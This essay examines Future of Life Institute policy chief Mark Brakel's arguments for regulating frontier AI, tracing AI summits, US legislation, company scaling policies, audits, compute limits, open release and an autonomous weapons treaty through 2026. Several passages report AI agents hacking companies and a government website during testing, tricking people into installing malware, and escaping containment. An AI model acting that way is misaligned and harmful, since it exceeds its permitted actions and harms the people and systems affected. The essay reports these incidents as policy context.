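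The summits did not stay six months apart. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* gave autumn 2024 as the expected date of the French summit, but France held it in February 2025, nine months after Seoul. India held the next one a year later. Brakel had heard a rumour that Canada would host a summit 18 months after Bletchley, but that summit never took place.

FLI had also urged the British government to invite China, and it did. FLI's newsletter said it had "encouraged" the invitation, which is accurate but doesn't show that FLI changed the government's mind. Brakel said that China was at first invited only to the first day, but had since gained a place on the smaller second day, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would chair. He was speaking on the morning of the second day, before the session, so he couldn't say whether China took part. China was not among the governments that agreed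 that day to work with companies on testing models before release.

British embassies did hold briefings on AI safety, as FLI had also suggested. Brakel attended one of these, a round table in Washington, two weeks before the summit. He was impressed that a diplomatic service, once it starts work, can reach far more people than a small community of academics and campaigners.

The 28 countries at Bletchley signed a declaration that recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI, but they did not commit to audits, monitoring of compute, limits on open-source models or a new global agency. There were still practical results. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, and the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by an international panel that Bengio chairs.

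Brakel was pleased with this, but he warned against celebrating too early. He said the pomp of the event "doesn't create enforcement agencies or hard law", and he looked to later summits to seek binding agreements. He judged Bletchley soundly but was too hopeful about the summits that followed.

### After Bletchley

Brakel was most excited to see American and Chinese officials on one stage. He doubted this could have happened at a summit in Washington or Beijing. Governments were competing to write the first AI rules, and he hoped regular contact would bring those rules closer together. Otherwise the world might end up with "two or three different processes that exist side by side".

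The two governments disagreed widely from the start. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegate, Wu Zhaohui, offered more dialogue on safety but called for making AI technology public under open-source terms, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. FLI wanted to restrict open-source release of the most powerful models.

The Seoul summit brought a little progress. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. By then Imane Bello was running FLI's work on the summits. Before the meeting, Future of Life Institute (2024) had recommended that the national safety institutes appoint a coordinator for their joint work.

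The positions were reversed in Paris, where China signed the final declaration and the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the event as a turn to "boosterism" that abandoned the caution of earlier meetings.

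Brookings put the number of recorded participants at the New Delhi summit of February 2026 at 600,000, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. A trade fair of that size can interest more countries in AI, but it is a poor setting for two rival powers to negotiate limits on their most advanced models. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the summit to promote a new scientific panel (*UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). The US delegation did not share his enthusiasm, and the Trump administration had told the UN the previous September that it rejected global governance of AI.

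The summits continue, but the separate processes Brakel feared now exist alongside them. China proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and the UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) counts the UN dialogue among the main changes since the start of 2025.

France tried again with a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". FLI's 2023 draft would have made such testing compulsory for dangerous models. The signatories set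 no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China joined.

Joint signatures are only a rough test of convergence, because governments can agree on a vague text and still write very different laws. But national laws don't support Brakel's hope any better. China already had binding rules for generative AI in 2023, while the United States has since withdrawn its main federal measure.

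### Congress and the White House

People other than Brakel did most of FLI's visible work with Congress. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 to prepare for legislation, and Tegmark took part. Landon Klein, then FLI's director of US policy, discussed the forums on television.

Brakel oversaw this work as head of policy, but there is little evidence of what he did himself. The only Washington meeting he mentioned in the podcast was one the British embassy held for American agencies. His AIDAQ biography lists several official briefings, but none to Congress. These accounts include no testimony or meetings with members of Congress. Lobbyists rarely publicize such meetings, so he may well have had some.

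In November 2023, Brakel said, Congress's interest in AI was "remarkably bipartisan" because both parties regretted having left social media unregulated for so long. Six months earlier, he said, members had needed basic briefings, and now they were discussing licences, registration of models and monitoring of computing clusters. But there was no single bill to debate. Representative Ted Lieu had proposed an agency, and senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed licences for some models. Brakel pointed out that Schumer's bill did not exist yet.

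Schumer's forums ended in May 2024 with a "roadmap" that left committees to draft the laws. Brakel was right about the bipartisan interest, but the parties found it easier to agree on opposing a proposal than on passing one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Brakel also worried about enforcement. He said that Biden's order gave most of this task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that "can't enforce anything", and he suggested the Department of Energy instead. He was right about NIST, whose standards are voluntary, but he overstated its role. The order's reporting rules for large models relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over companies. Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed something similar to Brakel's idea. Their September 2025 bill would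 require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, though there is no evidence that they got the idea from him.

A more serious weakness was that the next president could cancel the order, as Trump did. Brakel had welcomed it but said the country still needed "actual enforceable law" from Congress, and the order's quick end supports his view.

In its Bletchley recommendations, FLI urged the United States to "fast-track binding legislation" and to make sure companies kept their voluntary promises to the White House. It also wanted governments to license large training runs. By the midterm elections of November 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, though it had acted on narrower problems. In 2025, for example, it made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

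The states went further, and several have now passed frontier AI laws. Brakel had said they might copy parts of the AI Act, as California had done with European privacy law. But in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lawmakers behind three of these laws, calls recent incidents a "warning shot" and cites reports of AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

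FLI has tried to turn public unease into a movement that crosses party lines. Supporters of its call to prohibit superintelligence include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, FLI's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, issued a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning". Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) was more cautious. It found that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that candidates backed by safety groups had done well and strong federal legislation was now much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

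## Brakel's arguments for regulating frontier AI

Brakel made his fullest case for regulation in a podcast he recorded on the second morning of the Bletchley summit. The Future of Life Institute published it on 17 November 2023. The interviewer, Gus Docker, also worked for FLI. He raised most of the standard objections but didn't often press them.

Brakel's demands have grown. In January 2022, he and Otto Barten wrote a Dutch newspaper op-ed that warned of existential risk and suggested easy steps for the Dutch government, such as more safety research. By the time of the podcast, he wanted outside audits and backed limits on computing power. In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Most of his published reasoning still dates from 2023, and later events have tested much of it.

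### Starting before the danger is plain

Brakel argues that a democratic government needs years to start supervising AI companies, because it has to consult people, pass a law, set up an office and hire staff who understand the technology. In his view, a government that waits until AI is plainly dangerous will still be hiring when it should be enforcing rules. When he joined FLI in 2021, he met many people in AI safety who wanted to do more research first and call the government just before the systems became terribly dangerous. He found this "deeply frustrating".

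Brakel accepted, though, that even an early start on legislation may come too late if AI moves faster. He said that an uncontrollable system arriving before the law would be a "potentially massive problem", but that it made no sense to give up, and that technical safety research should continue alongside policy work. His reply is reasonable, since policy work is still worth doing if it has a fair chance of being in time.

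Docker also raised the opposite worry, that governments were rushing into rules before they understood the risks. Brakel responded by asking what people want AI for. He pointed to AlphaFold, which is very useful to biologists and didn't need the enormous general models that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic build. He argued that rules for the riskiest general models would not affect specialised systems like AlphaFold, so society could keep most of the benefits of AI.

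That addresses the burden of early regulation, but Docker had asked about its quality, and a rule that imposes little burden can still miss the danger. The claim about benefits is also open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page acknowledges that the companies building general systems promise that those systems will, for example, cure cancer.

Later in the interview, Brakel argued for "constructive ambiguity" in AI law. He said that if a law sets broad norms, legislators don't have to predict every new risk, and most companies will follow a sensible norm without a court's help. He admitted that companies also need some certainty. He had just given an example of unclear wording when he said that nobody really knows what "subliminal" means in the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

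The best support for an early start came from AI company employees who asked the US government in July 2026 for the means to slow development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that the tools for slowing it did not yet exist. Brakel had warned of much the same situation almost three years earlier.

### Too little law or too much

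Brakel thinks regulating AI too lightly is worse than regulating it too heavily. If legislators find a large gap in their AI law, they have to start again, without the excitement that helped pass the first law. He joked that a "second revised edition" gets no press coverage. If the law is too strict, society loses some benefits for a while but can relax the rules later, even if this takes "a couple of decades".

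Docker objected that rules often stay in place long after they have stopped being useful. Brakel agreed, but said that people who see a substantial risk of extinction should tolerate some delay. This concession weakens his argument more than he seemed to notice. If strict laws are as hard to change as weak ones, his case depends on how large the risk is and how much the law reduces it. A ten-year delay, for example, would achieve nothing if the risk were just as high at the end.

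The EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, less than two years after the law entered into force. Legislators can evidently relax a strict law much sooner than Brakel guessed, which counts against Docker's objection. But Brakel had imagined a society that loosens its rules after finding them unnecessary, and the EU postponed these before they had applied to anyone. Erring on the side of strict law is safer only if the law lasts long enough to do some good.

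Legislators can also reopen a law to strengthen it, as they did when they added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the bill that postponed the rules. But the addition was narrow and did not introduce outside certification of general-purpose models, which FLI considers a much larger gap. Brakel's claim that weak laws are hard to repair has held up so far.

The premise about extinction is harder to test. The Internet Governance Project (2026) mocked it by noting that three years after the pause letter "humans are still around" and US unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a poor objection, because three years of survival is little evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. But Brakel gave no estimate of the risk himself and relied on probabilities published by leading researchers. FLI likewise states on its AI page that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance of extinction. These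 figures show that many experts are worried, but they can't be checked against a record of earlier cases.

Brakel also argued from the risk of extinction that developers who expose others to serious harm should first get their permission. He didn't think people had a general right to be consulted about new technology, and gave the wheel as an example. He doubted that getting permission would ever work perfectly, and noted that the nuclear powers had never consulted the people elsewhere who would suffer in a nuclear winter.

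Brakel said that politicians could support most of his proposals without believing that artificial general intelligence is possible, since they would want companies to identify the risks of ordinary AI too. He also pointed to dangers from existing technology, such as military software that helps to start a nuclear war over Taiwan. These risks are enough to justify fairly undemanding measures, but justifying decades of delay would require the premise that AI could cause human extinction.

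### What company promises leave out

In the weeks before Bletchley, responsible scaling policies became a popular approach to frontier AI. Under such a policy, a company commits to adding safeguards to a model or holding it back when the model reaches stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic had published one with a scale of "AI safety levels". Brakel called this a "helpful commitment" that would help policymakers decide where to set their own rules. But he agreed with critics who said that putting "responsible" in front of "scaling" doesn't make AI safe.

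During the summit, FLI published a table comparing Anthropic's policy with the AI Act, Biden's executive order and other proposals. Brakel pointed out that the company policies neither required anyone to register a model nor settled who would be liable if one caused massive harm.

His deeper objection was that even if the people who run a company care about safety, the company has to make a profit, and a less careful rival can overtake it. An enforced rule would constrain both equally, so he thought companies would probably want one. He also had little faith that employees could reform AI companies from within, saying that oil company employees who worry about climate change haven't changed how their employers operate. He advised people starting a career in AI safety to join a government or a university.

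Supporters of scaling policies saw them as the pragmatic choice because stricter rules might never pass. Brakel's argument for more ambitious regulation was a better reply in Europe, which later adopted binding duties, than in the United States, where Congress passed none.

Later events have supported his doubts about the promises themselves. By June 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy. Fortune reported that the new version committed the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but left it "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before". Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied that it had given in to market pressure. Even by that account, the company loosened its promise partly because of competition. It could also meet its commitment to match rivals by doing very little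 if they did very little.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same problem, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argued that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

At the end of that month, leading AI and technology firms signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked the accord to public pressure over AI systems that had escaped containment. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. If the accord is only morally binding, no regulator can penalise a company that breaks it,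 which is the weakness Brakel described in 2023.

FLI's attitude to Anthropic changed sharply in 2026. When the company raised the idea of a pause in June, Aguirre said it "should give everyone hope" and offered to work with anyone who agreed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). In November the institute published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). FLI issued both under its own name, so they are weak evidence of what Brakel thinks of the company.

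### Disclosure and audits

Brakel's favourite regulatory tool is requiring companies to identify and publish the risks of their systems. His example was Facebook, which he said knew that its algorithm harmed the mental health of girls and young women but never told the public. The research that leaked in 2021 concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns, and recorded what teenagers reported, so it was weaker evidence of harm than he implied. Once a company has to publish a risk, journalists and legislators can ask about it, which gives the company a reason to make its safety team "work twice as hard". Brakel also wanted legal liability, but he expected much of the pressure on companies to come from concern for their reputation.

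He saw that company lawyers would resist, because a published list proves that the company knew of the danger. The same fear could lead a company to look less hard for risks, so someone outside the company probably needs to check its disclosures.

Another difficulty was less obvious in 2023. Brakel assumed that admitting its product is dangerous embarrasses a company, but an AI company can also use such a warning to advertise its product's power. Anthropic called for a pause days after it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics see announcements like this as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". The sceptics may be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but they have identified a weakness in Brakel's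 favourite tool.

Brakel wanted outside checks to take the form of audits. He used the word to mean that an independent body compares a company with fixed standards and the company faces a penalty if it fails. He disliked the word "evals", the field's abbreviation for evaluations, and hoped people would soon stop using it. He said that anyone can evaluate something, and that even a correct measurement, such as a person's height, can be a measurement of the wrong thing. Docker pointed out that the standards for audits would probably have to come from the evaluations Brakel was mocking. Brakel agreed, but objected that an evaluator without legal status can't make a company do anything.

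Brakel took the auditing model from finance, where it has a known flaw because companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed. An AI audit would need some protection against this conflict of interest, such as having a regulator choose the auditor.

Brakel also suggested limits on AI systems that act by themselves. A developer could connect a model to outside software in stages, after a risk assessment, instead of letting anyone do so on the day of release. This might prevent some accidents, but OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian website during testing. Regulators who want to prevent that kind of incident need rules for what happens inside the company.

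### Compute and open release

Brakel thought governments should first find out who in their country has large amounts of computing power. They could then set requirements that rise with the amount used, up to a hard cap. He also wanted governments to ask manufacturers whether the authorities could switch off large clusters of advanced chips without seeing what the chips were doing. He cited ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, as evidence that the chip trade can change. ASML had sold to anyone who could pay until an agreement between the American, Dutch and Japanese governments drew it into geopolitics.

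Brakel accepted that limits on compute would not stay effective. For example, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the cap and still build a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the cap began. He argued that the limits would still give time to pass legislation and educate policymakers.

His 2026 demand for limits on recursive self-improvement partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on a model's size. However, it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips from records of sales and electricity use, but they would need access to a company's internal work to learn how much its models contribute to its research.

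Brakel called the open release of AI models possibly the toughest question in AI governance. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Brakel worried that North Korea might use such a model to attack infrastructure, or that terrorists might use one to build a biological weapon. He conceded that researchers did not yet know how much the models of 2023 increased the risk of a biological attack.

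Brakel compared the restrictions he wanted to nuclear secrecy, under which American physicists may not publish instructions for a bomb. The comparison is loose because a bomb design has few peaceful uses, while a general model that could help a terrorist can also help many other people. Brakel did say that most models would face no restriction. He also warned against taking every defence of openness at face value, citing an argument by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, that Meta gains commercially when outside developers improve its models for free.

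Some opponents of restrictions have no such interest. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued in June 2026 that openness prevents a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while planning to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He wanted recursive self-improvement to be as widely available as possible, nearly the opposite of what Brakel demands.

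Brakel said that you can't fully have both openness and protection from ever more powerful AI systems, and he didn't claim to have solved this problem. To address concentrated power, he proposed putting the few most powerful systems under public control through an international body.

### The comparison with medicines

Critics also suspect that large AI companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), an article in the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, reported the view that the lobby against extinction risk mainly serves Big Tech. Brakel said he worried about this "somewhat", but compared AI regulation to drug licensing. People could once sell any potion and promise that it would bring your hair back. Licensing stopped this and left fewer producers in the drug market, which he argued society accepts because patients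 get medicines with some evidence behind them.

The comparison with drug regulation shows that rules can be worthwhile even when they concentrate a market, but it doesn't show that AI rules would be. Drug regulators have clinical trials, an established way to find out whether a product works and is safe. AI had no equivalent in 2023, as Brakel's own call for better standards implied. Other firms can also copy a drug once its patent expires, so the licensing system allows competition later.

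The charge that regulation entrenches large firms is weakest against rules that apply only to the most advanced models, since few small firms can afford to build those. In the podcast, Brakel spoke of targeting "the most risky systems". Four months earlier, though, he and Uuk had asked the EU to impose the full set of duties on every general-purpose system. That would have burdened small developers much more, and the comparison with medicines doesn't resolve this problem.

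### CERN for AI and the weapons treaty

Brakel wanted international institutions to do three jobs, though not necessarily in one organisation. Governments would do advanced AI research together, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Scientists would reach a shared view of the risks, faster than the UN's climate panel has done. The third job, which he thought was the hardest, was enforcing rules. He would start with the countries whose AI exposes the world to the most danger, because waiting for all 193 members of the UN would take too long.

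Docker pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all set out to build AI safely, and that each may have sped up the race by joining it. A public project could do the same. Brakel replied that governments would have to stop private rivals from taking excessive risks, perhaps with a hard limit on their compute. His proposed CERN for AI would therefore depend on a limit that he expected to become less effective over time. The CERN model also fits badly with his views on open release, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results.

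The plan depends above all on the United States and China, and the US government has since rejected global governance of AI. When other leaders called for pacing and coordination at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but asked for practical solutions.

On autonomous weapons, Brakel seemed to take the opposite position, wanting a treaty even if the United States, China and Russia refused to sign. He had three main worries. The first was that a machine might kill where a human would hold back. He retold a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, about a young girl in Afghanistan whom the Taliban had sent to scout Scharre's position. By Brakel's account, the laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but Scharre felt it would be wrong. The second was that it would be hard to hold a soldier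 responsible for every act of a swarm of 10,000 drones. Brakel worried most that American and Chinese systems near Taiwan might mistake a ray of sunlight for an attack and start a war within seconds.

He argued that a treaty without the great powers would still have some value, because many other countries buy and use these weapons. He mentioned Turkish exports and the danger to stability in North Africa. A treaty with enough members could also put pressure on countries outside it. His example was the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined but largely followed, with an exception for the Korean Peninsula. The great powers could also borrow ideas from the treaty for private agreements with each other.

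The landmine example has become less encouraging. The United States had already dropped its restrictions in 2020 and restored them in 2022, and in November 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. International norms influence countries outside a treaty, but apparently less when those countries or their allies expect to need the weapon.

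Brakel's two positions are still compatible, because in each case he would begin with the countries that create the risk. Only a few countries can build frontier AI, so an agreement without them would restrain almost nobody. Dozens can make or buy armed drones, so a treaty among them would change what armies do even if the United States and China stayed out. But such a treaty would do least to prevent what Brakel fears most, an accidental war between those two countries.

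Brakel noted in 2023 that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross wanted a treaty by 2026. In September 2026, at a New York forum that FLI co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still asking for negotiations to begin. They hoped talks would start in November at a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any great power among them can block a text. If that happens, supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the great powers, as the countries that banned landmines did in the 1990s.
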